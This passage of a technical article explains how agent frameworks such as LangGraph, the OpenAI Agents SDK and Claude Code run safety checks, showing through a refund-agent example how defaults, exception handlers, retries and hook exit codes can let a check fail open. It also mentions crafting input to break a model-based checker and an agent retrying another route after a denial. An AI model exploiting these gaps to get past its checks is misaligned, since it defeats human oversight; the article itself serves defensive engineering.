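# How Agent Framework Defaults Decide Whether Safety Checks Work

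## How an agent framework runs a safety check

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It reads a request, chooses an action such as a database query or a payment, receives the result and chooses again. The model only produces text, so other code has to carry out the actions it proposes. An agent framework is the software that runs this loop. LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Microsoft Agent Framework, LlamaIndex Workflows and CrewAI are agent frameworks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a similar loop, which developers can embed in their own programs.

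Developers who give an agent access to money, files or customer records usually add safety checks. A safety check is any code, model or person meant to stop an agent's action. It can take the form of a guardrail, a hook or an approval gate. A guardrail is a function inside the framework that inspects an input, an output or a tool call and can flag a problem. A hook is an external script or service that the framework calls at a fixed point, such as before a tool runs. An approval gate pauses the run until a person approves or rejects an action.

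None of these checks can block an action by itself. The framework determines when to call the check, how long to wait for it, and what to do with the result, using defaults for anything the developer hasn't set. A check can therefore correctly identify an unsafe action without stopping it.

### The agent loop

A tool is an action the model can request, written in code as an ordinary function with a name, a description and some arguments. OpenAI's *Running agents* divides the agent loop into five steps. The framework calls the model with the prepared input, then inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the framework executes them and repeats the loop. If the model has handed the conversation to another specialist agent, the framework switches to that agent and repeats the loop. If the output is a final answer with no tool calls, the run ends. Anthropic describes much the same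 cycle for its Agent SDK, where a quick question might take two or three turns and a large coding task dozens of tool calls. That loop runs until the model finishes on its own, unless the developer limits turns or spending.

For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent with two tools: `look_up_order`, which takes an order number and returns the record, and `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount and sends the money. The shop's one rule is that every refund needs clearance. A customer writes that the kettle in order 5512 arrived broken. The framework passes this message to the model along with descriptions of both tools, and the model replies with a call to `look_up_order`. The framework runs the function, adds the record to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then proposes a call to `issue_refund` for $80.

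At this point, the proposed refund is only structured text containing a tool name and two arguments. No money moves until the framework dispatches the call, so a check has to stop the refund before then.

The interval matters for `issue_refund` because that tool has a side effect, which is a change outside the program that the framework cannot undo, such as a payment or an email. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) counts a side effect as executed at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke it on its own.

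Some frameworks run a graph of steps instead of a single loop. In LangGraph, each step, called a node, is a function that reads and updates a shared state. LangGraph runs nodes in rounds called supersteps. In each one, the scheduled nodes run in parallel, and then the framework applies their updates together. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, explains that nodes cannot read one another's updates during a superstep. A reducer is the rule that combines several updates to the same field, for instance by appending each one to a list. If the developer doesn't define one, LangChain says, a new update overwrites the old value.

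### Where a check can sit

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes four positions for a safety check, which differ in what they can prevent in the refund agent. An input guardrail checks the customer's message before the main model runs. It can block an abusive request, but it cannot evaluate the refund because the model has not yet proposed one. A tool guardrail wraps `issue_refund` and receives the exact order number and amount. An output guardrail checks the agent's final answer. It can hold back a reply that contains a card number, but by then the refund has gone out.

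The remaining position is the approval gate. OpenAI's example is similar to the shop's. A support agent has a `cancel_order` tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the SDK records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the interruption with a saved state of the run. The application approves or rejects the call, then resumes the same run from that state. The application can store the state, so the reviewer doesn't have to answer immediately.

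Checks also differ in the results they can return. OpenAI's *Guardrails* lists three for a tool guardrail in the OpenAI Agents SDK: allow the call, reject it with a message, or throw an exception. In Anthropic's SDK, a hook that runs before a tool can allow, deny, ask or defer, according to Anthropic. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, includes guardrails that pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter. After receiving feedback, the agent can revise its plan and retry up to a set limit.

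A rejection message leaves the model running, while an exception ends the run. Anthropic notes that Claude typically responds to a denied call by trying a different approach or reporting that it could not proceed. If the refund agent has another way to move money, it may therefore try it after a rejection message. The OpenAI Agents SDK uses the term "tripwire" for the signal that a guardrail has found a problem, and raises it as an exception. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* lists tripwires alongside the exceptions for malformed model output and for runs that exceed their turn limit. An error handler written too broadly can therefore catch safety rejections along with ordinary failures.

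Not every rule should be enforced at these points. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose that a rule is a candidate for run-time enforcement only if the system can observe the event before or at the moment of action, the rule is precise enough to automate, and intervention can come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task. They separately consider whether logs or other records could later be used to reconstruct what happened if enforcement is imperfect. The refund rule fits the three conditions well because the tool call includes the amount before any money moves, and a refund either has clearance or doesn't. A rule like "treat customers fairly" is too vague to automate, and a better framework would not change that. When the refund rule fails in practice, though, the rule itself is unlikely to be the cause.

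### A check that works

Suppose the shop attaches a guardrail to `issue_refund` that compares each proposed refund with the payment records. The model proposes an $80 refund for order 5512. The framework passes the order number and amount to the guardrail and waits for the result before running the tool. The guardrail finds that the shop already refunded this order last week and rejects the refund. The framework then skips the tool and tells the model that the refund was not approved. The model cannot reach the payment service another way, because every call to `issue_refund` goes through the same guardrail.

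The check worked because five conditions held, and a framework default can break any of them.

1. **The framework calls the check.** In the OpenAI Agents SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so a refund specialist that takes over the conversation midway runs without its own. In Anthropic's SDK, the setting `allowed_tools` approves the listed tools automatically. A developer who takes it for a list of the tools an agent may use, and puts `issue_refund` on it, has removed the approval prompt. Tools missing from the list remain available.
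2. **The check finishes before the side effect.** The JavaScript version of the OpenAI SDK starts input guardrails alongside the model by default, to save time. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools when the guardrail objects. In a graph framework, a check and a refund that share a superstep run side by side.
3. **The check returns a verdict.** Scripts crash, services time out and models give replies that no program can parse. Something then has to stand in for the missing verdict, and some defaults supply "no objection".
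4. **The framework acts on the verdict.** Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, a security vendor's documentation for its add-on to the SDK, tells developers not to deny a call by raising an exception, because a default error function may swallow it. Hook scripts have a comparable problem with exit codes, since an error code that looks like a refusal may not block anything.
5. **Every route to the tool passes through the check.** OpenAI's tool guardrails cover the functions that a developer defines as tools, while hosted tools and the built-in shell, computer and patching tools bypass them. An approval gate may pause only its own branch while an action running in parallel goes ahead, which Khan calls a sibling leak. And when a LangGraph run resumes after a pause, the interrupted node starts again from its beginning and repeats any side effect that came before the pause.

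Security engineers have long used the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every route pass through the check. Khan explicitly makes it the precondition for a repair outside the framework, because a gate can only hold the actions that reach it.

Developers have little reason to suspect any of this. Someone who clicks "reject" on a refund expects that the refund did not happen. Khan argues that the names of a framework's controls and its documentation encourage this expectation, even though it isn't part of a formal specification. Khan calls the result a contract mismatch and leaves open whether any particular gap is a bug or a design choice. That seems right, because most of the defaults above have a sensible motive, usually speed or uninterrupted service, and become a problem when a developer relies on them for safety.

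### Fail-open and fail-closed

When a check breaks, it fails open if the framework lets the action go ahead and fails closed if the framework refuses it. Neither term applies when a check runs properly and rejects the action. If the shop's payment records go offline from midnight until morning, a fail-open check lets every refund through unexamined during that time, and a fail-closed check blocks them all.

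Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has an optional component that fails open in several ways. Before a tool runs, a model judges whether the security policy permits the call and gives one of three answers: allow, deny, or let the user decide. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) reports that the surrounding code returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty or can't be parsed, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the six return paths allow the call. Two later guards fail closed when a checker throws an exception, but they never fire because the component has already turned each failure into an ordinary "allow".

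The terms in product documentation can be misleading. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, a separate package from the Agents SDK, describes a default called "Fail-Safe Mode", which fails open. If a guardrail cannot execute, for example because of an invalid model name, it reports that its tripwire has not triggered, and the system continues. Developers must switch on the stricter "Fail-Secure Mode", which raises an exception instead. OpenAI's guidance for authorized cybersecurity agents, however, advises developers to fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable.

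In computer security, "fail-safe" long meant nearly the opposite of what OpenAI means by it. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out fail-safe defaults as a design principle for protecting information in computers, crediting the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule explicitly grants it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error tends to make the system refuse a legitimate request, and the person refused soon finds out. If a system instead allows access unless a rule forbids it, an error tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Nearly the same argument applies to the refund agent, since a customer wrongly denied a refund will write again, but one who gets a refund by mistake probably won't.

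As Massacci points out, the principle assumes that denied access is a safe state. A 2012 revision of the principles renamed this one "deny by default", which describes the behaviour without implying that denial is always safe.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across clusters of machines, offers a precedent for changing such a default and a test of that premise. Every change to a cluster goes through a component called the API server. Before accepting a change, the API server can call an admission webhook, an external service that can reject the change, much as an agent framework calls a hook before a tool call. The `failurePolicy` field determines what happens when the call to the webhook fails. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* defines two values for it: `Ignore`, which lets the request continue, and `Fail`, which rejects it. The call also counts as failed if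 the webhook doesn't answer in time, by default within ten seconds.

Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that the default changed from `Ignore` to `Fail` in version 1 of the webhook interface, which has been available since Kubernetes 1.16. Kubernetes (2019) scheduled that release for September 2019. The project kept serving the older beta interface until release 1.22, so in the meantime a configuration that left the field blank would fail open under the beta interface and fail closed under version 1.

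Gatekeeper, a policy tool that works as an admission webhook, overrides the platform's new default and sets the field back to `Ignore`. OPA Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, from the documentation for version 3.17, acknowledges that policies are not enforced while the webhook is down, and relies on a later audit to find any violations admitted in the meantime. That is defensible for a misconfigured cluster resource, which an administrator can delete, but an audit of refunds would find mistakes only after the money had been sent.

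Gatekeeper's caution has a basis, because failing closed can also do damage. The blogger zwindler's *kyverno killed my api server. again* (February 2026) describes an upgrade after which the API server restarted but did nothing useful. The logs showed that a webhook belonging to Kyverno, another policy tool, had rejected the API server's own request to create a default network range, and they gave a failed network connection as the reason. *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, describes an outage in which a webhook blocked the writes that would have restarted it, so the cluster could not recover by itself.

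In those clusters, denial was not a safe state. For `issue_refund` it nearly always is, because the customer can wait while a member of staff looks into it, and the shop can still pay the next day. The choice is less clear for the same agent's `look_up_order`, since refusing every lookup during an outage would shut down customer service to prevent a read that changes nothing. The sensible default depends on the tool, so a single framework-wide setting cannot suit both.

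## What the framework does when a check raises an exception

When a check breaks, the framework often finds out through an exception. An exception is a signal that a function raises when it cannot, or will not, finish normally. The function stops at once, skipping its remaining lines, and the exception travels up through the functions that called it until one of them catches it. If none does, the program stops. (Hook scripts run as separate programs and report through exit codes instead.)

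Exceptions work well for safety checks because raising one just before a payment stops the payment from running. But any function higher in the call stack can catch the exception and continue, and frameworks contain several functions written to do that.

### Verdicts and breakdowns

In the shop's refund agent, the check might look like this:

```python
class RefundBlocked(Exception):
    """The refund breaks a rule."""

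def check_refund(order_id, amount):
    record = payment_records.get(order_id)
    if record.already_refunded:
        raise RefundBlocked(order_id)
```

`RefundBlocked` is a verdict, raised when the check runs and finds an earlier refund. If the payment records are offline, `payment_records.get` raises a connection error instead. This is a breakdown, and the check has not determined whether the refund is proper. *Error handling*, part of the security company Mend's documentation for its guardrails library, lists bad configuration, a missing dependency, an invalid model name and a network error inside the check as causes of breakdowns. It separates these from policy hits, where the content has triggered a rule.

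Code that handles exceptions from rejections and network faults in the same way will get one of them wrong. If it catches every exception and continues, it pays refunds that the check rejected. If it treats every exception as a rejection, it blocks improper refunds, but during an outage the agent tells customers with broken kettles that their refunds violated a rule. Staff then see many rejections in the records and may not look for a network fault. Retrying causes a similar problem, because it makes sense after a network fault but not after a rejection.

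Some designs deliberately accept false rejections. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate between a language model and the robot it controls. The gate refuses an action if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, or the policy checker raises an exception. It returns a reason code with each refusal, so an operator can tell a forbidden action from a broken checker.

Some interfaces have no return value for a check that could not finish. OpenAI's *runToolInputGuardrails*, a reference page for the JavaScript edition of the Agents SDK, lists two possible results for the function: allow, or reject with a message. Neither result fits a guardrail that cannot reach its database. The guardrail could raise an exception, but the SDK already uses exceptions to report tripwires, which are verdicts from checks that ran.

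A failed check can also produce a verdict without raising an exception. In OpenAI's sample input guardrail, a second agent judges whether a user wants help with math homework, and the tripwire fires only if `result.finalOutput?.isMathHomework === true`. The `?.` operator returns `undefined` when there is no final output. Since `undefined` is not `true`, a missing answer passes the check. This hardly matters for homework, but a refund check copied from the sample would fail open without raising an exception. Gemini CLI's policy enforcer has the same weakness. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, fail-open handling alone accounts for 44% of the conflicting verdicts, though the study covers many kinds of model call, not only safety checks.

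### The tool's error handler

Suppose the developer puts the check on the first line of the refund tool in the OpenAI Agents SDK:

```python
@function_tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    check_refund(order_id, amount)
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The check raises `RefundBlocked`, which exits `issue_refund` before the payment line. The SDK catches the exception, so the loop continues. According to OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese edition of the Python SDK's page on tools, a function called `default_tool_error_function` sends the model a message that an error occurred.

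The check has stopped this call, and no money has moved. But the exception never reaches the application. If the developer wrote `except RefundBlocked` around the whole run to end the conversation and alert staff, that code doesn't execute. The model receives the rejection as a tool error, much as it would if the payment service had crashed, so it may try again.

If a check runs after the payment, perhaps to compare the amount paid with the amount requested, its exception produces the same kind of error message as one raised before the payment. The model may then treat the refund as failed and call the tool again, which would pay the customer twice.

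Developers can pass `failure_error_function=None` to make the SDK re-raise tool errors instead of converting them. The setting also affects errors unrelated to safety checks. OpenAI notes that it lets through the exception for invalid JSON from the model, so a malformed argument that the model could have corrected reaches the application as an error.

Arcjet's add-on avoids the problem by returning the denial as data. In the JavaScript edition, the model receives an object with a reason, a message and, where relevant, the number of seconds to wait before retrying. A thrown exception would lose those fields. However, the SDK marks the denied call as "completed" and the refusal appears only in the payload, so a dashboard that counts completed refund calls would include refunds that never happened.

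Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models, handles an exception according to its type. UK AISI's *Custom Tools* lists errors that Inspect reports to the model by default. They include `PermissionError`, which the document defines as inadequate permission to read or write a file. A Python programmer might well raise the same exception to mean "this refund is not permitted", and Inspect would then report that verdict to the model as a tool error.

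### Retry policies in LangGraph

A developer using LangGraph can give the check its own node, with an edge from `check_refund` to `issue_refund`. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes what happens when a node raises an exception. If the node has a retry policy, the policy determines whether LangGraph runs the node again. When the retries run out, LangGraph calls the node's error handler. If there is no handler, the exception bubbles up and fails the run. Without a retry policy or an error handler, a check that raises an exception stops the refund, so the graph fails closed.

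Retrying is the right response to many breakdowns, because a network fault may clear within a second. But LangGraph's default rule for choosing which exceptions to retry also matches many that checks raise to report a verdict. In Python, the rule covers every exception except certain built-in types, such as `ValueError`, `TypeError` and `RuntimeError`, and their subclasses. `RefundBlocked` derives directly from `Exception`, so LangGraph would retry it.

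The JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Fault tolerance* gives a default of three attempts in all, with a wait of half a second before the first retry and one second before the next. If the check looks up a payment record, the shop gets the same rejection three times and loses about a second and a half. But if the check relies on a language model's judgment, retrying can change the outcome. Suppose the model wrongly clears an improper refund one time in ten, independently on each attempt. Three attempts would let through 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of improper refunds instead of 10%, because the run continues after a single clearance.

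The developer can prevent this with a custom `retry_on` rule that excludes `RefundBlocked`, and LangChain's sample code does the same for a custom error class. The built-in rule doesn't retry an HTTP 403 response ("forbidden") but does retry a 503 ("service unavailable"), so a clearance service that uses these codes correctly needs no further configuration for either case.

A retry repeats the whole node. If the check and the payment share a node, and the process crashes after the payment succeeds, the next attempt can pay again. LangChain recommends an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request and ignore it. A key generated inside the node would be lost in a crash, and the next attempt would generate a new one, so the key must be built from saved data that stays the same across attempts, such as the order number. The key prevents a second payment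 only if the provider supports idempotency keys.

### Error handlers that route past the check

LangGraph's error handlers are meant to keep a run going after an exception. A handler receives the current state and the exception, and can update the state and send the run to another node. In LangChain's example, `charge_payment` fails, and the handler records the failure and sends the run to `finalize`.

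That is reasonable for a payment node. When a payment node fails, moving on leaves the payment undone. When a check node fails, moving on can leave the payment unchecked. A handler written for the first situation looks harmless when attached to `check_refund`:

```python
def keep_going(state, error: NodeError):
    return Command(
        update={"status": "recovered"},
        goto="issue_refund",
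    )
```

With this handler, every refund goes through while the payment records are offline. Since `RefundBlocked` is also an exception, so does every refund that the check rejects. A safer version uses the exception to tell the two apart and sends both to a person:

```python
def hold_refund(state, error: NodeError):
    rejected = isinstance(error.error, RefundBlocked)
    return Command(
        update={"status": "rejected" if rejected else "check unavailable"},
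        goto="staff_review",
    )
```

A check node can have an error handler that its author doesn't know about, because `set_node_defaults` applies one handler to every node in a graph. LangChain suggests using it to mark a background job as failed. The sample handler for this, in LangChain's JavaScript edition, only updates a status field and does not specify a next node. *Fault tolerance* does not say whether the graph then follows the failed node's ordinary edge, which in the shop's graph leads from `check_refund` to `issue_refund`. If it does, a handler meant to record failures would disable the check during every outage. The developer can find out by making the check raise an exception in a test and seeing whether `issue_refund` runs.

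A subgraph, which is a graph nested inside a node of a larger graph, doesn't inherit the parent's defaults, but an exception it doesn't catch still surfaces at the parent node. A handler there can catch the exception and let the run continue, even though the check may appear to have no handler inside the subgraph.

Two of LangChain's recommendations also conflict. LangChain suggests moving side effects that a provider cannot deduplicate out of nodes that retry, for example into an error handler. But a retry policy set for the whole graph applies to error handlers too, so a payment moved into a handler for safety could run more than once.

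These handlers are fairly new and require LangGraph 1.2 in Python or 1.4 in JavaScript. A graph that used to fail closed may behave differently after someone upgrades LangGraph and adds a default handler.

Other products offer similar ways to handle exceptions. In LlamaIndex Workflows, according to LlamaIndex, an exception fails the run once the retries run out, unless the developer has declared a `@catch_error` handler. The handler can end the run gracefully, send it elsewhere or raise a new exception. Ending gracefully keeps the refund from going out, but the calling program may treat the run as successful. IBM's Orchestrate platform lets developers set an error branch for each node, which makes the destination explicit. *Error handling*, in GitHub's Copilot SDK documentation, describes an error hook that can respond with "retry" or "skip". GitHub labels each error as coming from a model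 call, tool execution, the system or user input. None of these labels identifies a safety check, so a hook that skips errors by label could not treat a broken check differently from other errors with the same label.

### Why an interrupt bypasses the handlers

LangGraph also uses an exception to pause for approval. According to LangChain, when a node calls `interrupt()`, LangGraph raises a special exception, and the runtime catches it, saves the state and waits for an answer.

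LangGraph exempts the exception that pauses a run from retry policies and error handlers, because a pause is not a failure. A retry policy would run the node again and repeat the question, and an error handler could let the run continue while a reviewer was still considering the refund.

The exemption does not extend to the developer's own code:

```python
def refund_node(state):
    approved = True
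    try:
        approved = interrupt("Refund $80?")
    except Exception:
        log.warning("approval step failed")
    if approved:
        payments.refund(state["order_id"], 80)
```

Here `except Exception` catches the exception that `interrupt()` raises to pause the run. The assignment never happens, `approved` keeps its starting value, and the refund goes out without anyone seeing the question. Starting `approved` at `False` would block the refund, but the reviewer still wouldn't get the question. LangChain tells developers not to wrap `interrupt()` in a broad `try` block and to catch only specific exception types.

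A user on LangChain's forum ran into this in the thread *Raising GraphInterrupt Manually*. The user had put an approval question and the database operation it guarded inside one `try` block. The code caught `GraphInterrupt` by name and raised it again, which passes the pause upward. A reply describes the exception as internal to LangGraph's control flow.

Combining two official samples can produce the same fault. LangChain recommends placing `interrupt()` inside a tool when the approval logic should stay with that tool. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* shows a node that runs a tool inside a `try` block, catches any error and returns it to the model as text so that the model can correct itself. If the tool inside that node pauses for approval, the `catch` block intercepts the pause and the model gets a message beginning "Tool error". The refund isn't paid, but the reviewer never receives the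 request.

### The OpenAI Guardrails library

OpenAI's Guardrails library stops when a check flags a problem but continues when the check itself hits an error. OpenAI's *Runtime* reproduces the source code, which shows how the library handles the two cases.

The function `run_guardrails` runs each guardrail inside a `try` block. If the guardrail raises an exception, the library writes an error to the log and checks the setting `raise_guardrail_errors`. The default is `False`, and in that case the library builds a result with these values:

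- `tripwire_triggered=False`
- `execution_failed=True`
- `original_exception`, which holds the error

After all the guardrails finish, the library checks for results with `tripwire_triggered=True` and raises an exception if it finds one. The broken guardrail's result doesn't have this value, so the request proceeds. This is the library's "Fail-Safe Mode", described in the source code as treating execution errors "as safe". OpenAI's *TypeScript quickstart* gives the same default, as does Mend's library, which uses the same name for the setting.

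The application therefore has access to the information it needs to fail closed, but it has to check for it. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains how to suppress the exception and inspect the results manually. Its sample code checks only `tripwire_triggered` in each result, so an application that copies it will not detect a guardrail that never ran.

The library's behaviour depends on two independent settings:

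| Setting | The guardrail finds a violation | The guardrail breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Raises an exception | Continues, with the failure in the results |
| `suppress_tripwire=True` | Continues, with the violation in the results | Continues, with the failure in the results |
| `raise_guardrail_errors=True` | Raises an exception | Raises an exception |

When `execution_failed` is true, a developer can't stop the request by raising an exception in `result_handler`, a callback that receives each result. OpenAI's code catches any exception from the callback, logs it and continues.

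Some mistakes do stop the program under the defaults. The library raises an error if a guardrail's configuration doesn't fit the expected format, or if the application hasn't supplied the context the guardrail requires. A missing field, for example, stops the application immediately. An invalid model name, such as a misspelt one, causes an error only when the guardrail runs, and the application can then keep running indefinitely without that guardrail.

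The library runs its guardrails concurrently in a Python task group. When one raises an exception in strict mode, the task group cancels the others and wraps the exception in an exception group. An ordinary `except ConnectionError` around the call will not catch that group. The request still stops, which matters most, but the developer's code for explaining the outage to the customer may not run.

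Strict mode also doesn't help if the application discards the exception. The sample in OpenAI's TypeScript quickstart catches every error, prints a message if the error is a tripwire and does nothing otherwise. If an application handled errors this way and then went on to pay the refund, a broken guardrail would have no effect, even in strict mode. The TypeScript sample in OpenAI's page on tripwires is better because it rethrows any other error.

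OpenAI's advice that cybersecurity agents should fail closed is the opposite of the library's default, but the two address different uses. The advice concerns individual tool calls with serious side effects, while the quickstart's first examples are a URL filter, a moderation check and a scan for personal data, all applied to text going into or out of a model. Missing a moderation check on a chat reply is a smaller problem than letting an unreviewed attack run on a production server.

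That distinction helps explain the default but is a weaker justification for it, because the library also guards tools. OpenAI's `GuardrailAgent` for the Agents SDK checks for prompt injection before and after each tool call by testing whether the action matches what the user wanted. The quickstart describes a separate setting for violations, which by default blocks the call and lets the agent continue, but it describes no stricter default for when the detector itself fails. A developer who adds `GuardrailAgent` to the refund agent should set the error mode explicitly and test it with an invalid model name.

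### Defaults compared

The table below shows what happens by default in the cases above when code raises an exception because it has broken.

| Where the exception arises | Default result | How to change or detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Function tool, OpenAI Agents SDK for Python | The model receives an error message and the run continues | `failure_error_function=None` |
| Node in LangGraph | The run fails | Add a retry policy or an error handler |
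| Step in LlamaIndex Workflows | The run fails after any retries | Add a `@catch_error` handler |
| Guardrail in OpenAI's Guardrails library | The request continues | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Guardrail in Mend's library | The request continues | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Direct call to Arcjet's `guard()` | The call returns "allow" and records that it failed open | Test `has_failed_open()` |
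| Arcjet's wrapper around a tool | The tool does not run | `on_guard_error="allow"` |

In this small group, the two workflow frameworks fail closed and the two dedicated guardrail libraries fail open. LangGraph and LlamaIndex Workflows probably fail closed because they treat a check like any other code, and a program normally stops on an error it doesn't handle. The guardrail libraries sit in front of an application that already works, and their designers presumably didn't want an added component to stop it from running.

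### The case for failing open

That motive has some merit, because each check is another service that can fail. If a request must pass four independent checks, and each works 99.9% of the time, all four work about 99.6% of the time. A shop with 10,000 requests a day would turn away roughly 40 of them because of faults in the checks themselves, and most of those would come from honest customers.

Failing closed causes less disruption when the check and the agent fail together. If both use the same model provider, an outage already stops the agent from proposing refunds, so failing closed adds little disruption. The argument against failing closed is strongest when the check depends on something the agent doesn't otherwise need.

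Failing open is cheaper when the expected loss from improper refunds is less than the expected cost of holding back legitimate ones. Let *q* be the share of refunds that the check would have rejected, *L* the loss from paying one of them, and *C* the cost of holding back a legitimate one. During an outage, failing open costs an average of *qL* per request, and failing closed costs (1 − *q*)*C*. If 1% of refunds are improper and each legitimate refund held for manual review costs the shop $5 in staff time and goodwill, failing open is cheaper for any refund below about $495, including the $80 kettle.

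On those invented figures, the availability argument holds for small refunds, but the calculation assumes that *q* stays at 1% while the check is down. Dishonest customers who notice that refunds are going through have a strong incentive to request more. If half the requests become improper, the break-even point falls to $5.

An attacker may also be able to make the check break down. A check that asks a model for a verdict has to parse the reply, and the model reads text that the customer wrote. With a fail-open parser like Gemini CLI's, text that garbles the reply could get a request through just as well as text that persuades the model to approve it. Average rates of improper requests are therefore a poor guide to the risk from a fault that the requester can trigger.

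The argument also depends on the fault being temporary. The shop can count the refunds that went out during a network outage once it ends, but a misspelt model name stays in place until somebody notices it. As Saltzer and Schroeder argued, errors that let requests through are easy to miss, and here the only sign is a line in the log.

Advice on keeping agents available doesn't usually recommend skipping a failed component. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* tells developers to expect tool failures and provide an alternative tool, a degraded mode or a manual process. This guidance covers tools in general, but the same options suit a broken check. The refund agent could retry the payment records, then consult a nightly copy, and finally pass the case to a member of staff. These steps keep the service running without assuming the check would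 have approved the refund.

Arcjet's basic `guard()` call, which applications use to screen incoming messages, fails open by default, while its wrapper around tools fails closed. Arcjet advises failing open only where the developer can accept the action "without a complete security decision". This division seems sensible as long as the agent's tools have their own checks, because an incoming message changes nothing by itself.

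Robots are a harder case, because doing nothing can be dangerous when a machine is already moving or pressing against someone. *AuthGuard-R* acknowledges that failing closed reduces availability when the gate, the clock or the network is down. It lets the operator use a separate policy to authorize in advance a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping motion, releasing dangerous force or calling for human help. All other actions still require a working gate. For the shop, the equivalent list might contain `look_up_order` and a tool that hands the conversation to staff, while `issue_refund` would wait until the payment records are available again.

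## Hook scripts in coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor let developers add safety checks as hooks. Most hooks run as separate programs, so when an exception ends a script, the agent receives only what the script printed and a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure.

Suppose the shop's staff issue refunds through Claude Code, and a Python hook calls `check_refund` before each one. If the shop has already refunded the order, `check_refund` raises `RefundBlocked` and Python exits with code 1. Claude Code treats code 1 as an error in the hook, not as a decision to block the refund, so by default the hook doesn't stop it.

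### How Claude Code resolves a hook

The event for such a check is `PreToolUse`, which fires after the model has chosen a tool and its arguments but before the tool runs. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* works through an example that blocks `rm -rf`, a shell command that deletes a directory and everything in it:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
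        "args": [],
        "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/block-rm.sh",
        "if": "Bash(rm *)"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

If the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, Claude Code goes through five steps:

1. **Event.** `PreToolUse` fires, and Claude Code describes the proposed call in JSON, a text format for structured data.
2. **Matcher.** Claude Code compares the matcher with the name of the tool. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, so the hook stays in play.
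3. **Condition.** The optional `if` field looks at the arguments too. `Bash(rm *)` also matches an `rm` inside a longer command, but for `npm test` the script would never start.
4. **Handler.** The script reads the JSON, finds `rm -rf` and prints a decision, `"permissionDecision": "deny"`, with a reason.
5. **Decision.** Claude Code cancels the call and gives the model the reason.

When the script finds nothing wrong, it exits with code 0 and prints nothing. Claude Code then applies its ordinary permission rules to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

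When a hook breaks, the call usually still goes through the normal permission process, so the action doesn't always run. Someone may still see a prompt and click "no". The danger is greatest when the developer has approved the tool in advance or turned prompts off. Developers also have the most reason to rely on a hook in these setups because, according to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, a hook's denial normally holds even when prompts are off.

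If several hooks match, Claude Code runs them in parallel and applies the strictest decision. One working hook can therefore block a call even if the others crash.

### Exit code 1 does not block

Exit code 2 blocks the call. Most other codes produce what Anthropic calls a non-blocking error, where Claude Code shows a notice in the transcript and carries on. What the script printed matters as well. For a `PreToolUse` hook with default settings, the combinations work out like this:

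| The script printed | Exit 0 | Exit 2 | Any other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid JSON decision | The decision applies | Blocks, even if the decision was "allow" | The decision applies |
| Broken JSON | Does not block | Blocks | Does not block |
| Plain text or nothing | No objection | Blocks | Does not block |

The last column is surprising because code 1 is the usual Unix code for failure, and many linters and test runners return it when they find a problem. If a developer registers one of them directly as a hook, a notice appears in the transcript but the hook doesn't block the action. Anthropic warns about this and tells developers to use `exit 2` for any hook that enforces a policy.

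A guide to hook errors from The Prompt Shelf also gets the rule wrong. It describes a formatting hook on a machine where the formatter is missing. The shell returns 127, its code for "command not found", and the guide concludes that Claude Code will block every file edit. Under Anthropic's rules, the edits go ahead. The mistake does little harm with a formatter, but a developer who believed it would expect a missing safety check to stop the agent.

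### Eleven hooks that never started

The largest documented failure of this kind involved exit code 127. According to Mercer, in *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*, a user reported in Claude Code issue 81458 that eleven `PreToolUse` hooks had missed 6,865 invocations in a single session. The project's path contained a space, and the hook commands didn't quote the path. Claude Code passes such commands to the shell, which splits the path at the space and looks for a program named by the part before it. Claude Code recorded exit code 127 each time, and the tool calls went ahead.

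The figures are second-hand, and Todd Mercer is a pen name for the developer-tools team at Aident, a company that sells integrations for agents. But the mechanism is consistent with Anthropic's documentation, which gives the example of a policy hook that never runs because its path is mistyped.

The user had little reason to suspect a fault. Mercer notes that in a failure like this, the `/hooks` menu still lists the hook, and the script works when someone runs it by hand. Having eleven hooks didn't help, because one fault disabled them all.

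The fix is to add an `args` field, even an empty one, as in the configuration above. Claude Code then starts the program without a shell, so a path with a space stays intact.

Hooks can also stop working. A user of Qoder, another coding agent, reports in *hook failed* that every command hook on a Windows machine began to fail after an update, including a script that only exited with code 0.

### Timeouts and unreachable services

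A hook that starts may still not finish. Anthropic gives these default time limits:

| Type of hook | What it does | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| `command` | Runs a script | 10 minutes |
| `http` | Sends the call to a web service | 10 minutes |
| `mcp_tool` | Calls a tool on a connected server | 10 minutes |
| `prompt` | Asks a model for a verdict | 30 seconds |
| `agent` | Starts a second agent to investigate | 1 minute |

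Some events have shorter limits. The first three types get 30 seconds when they check a user's prompt, for example.

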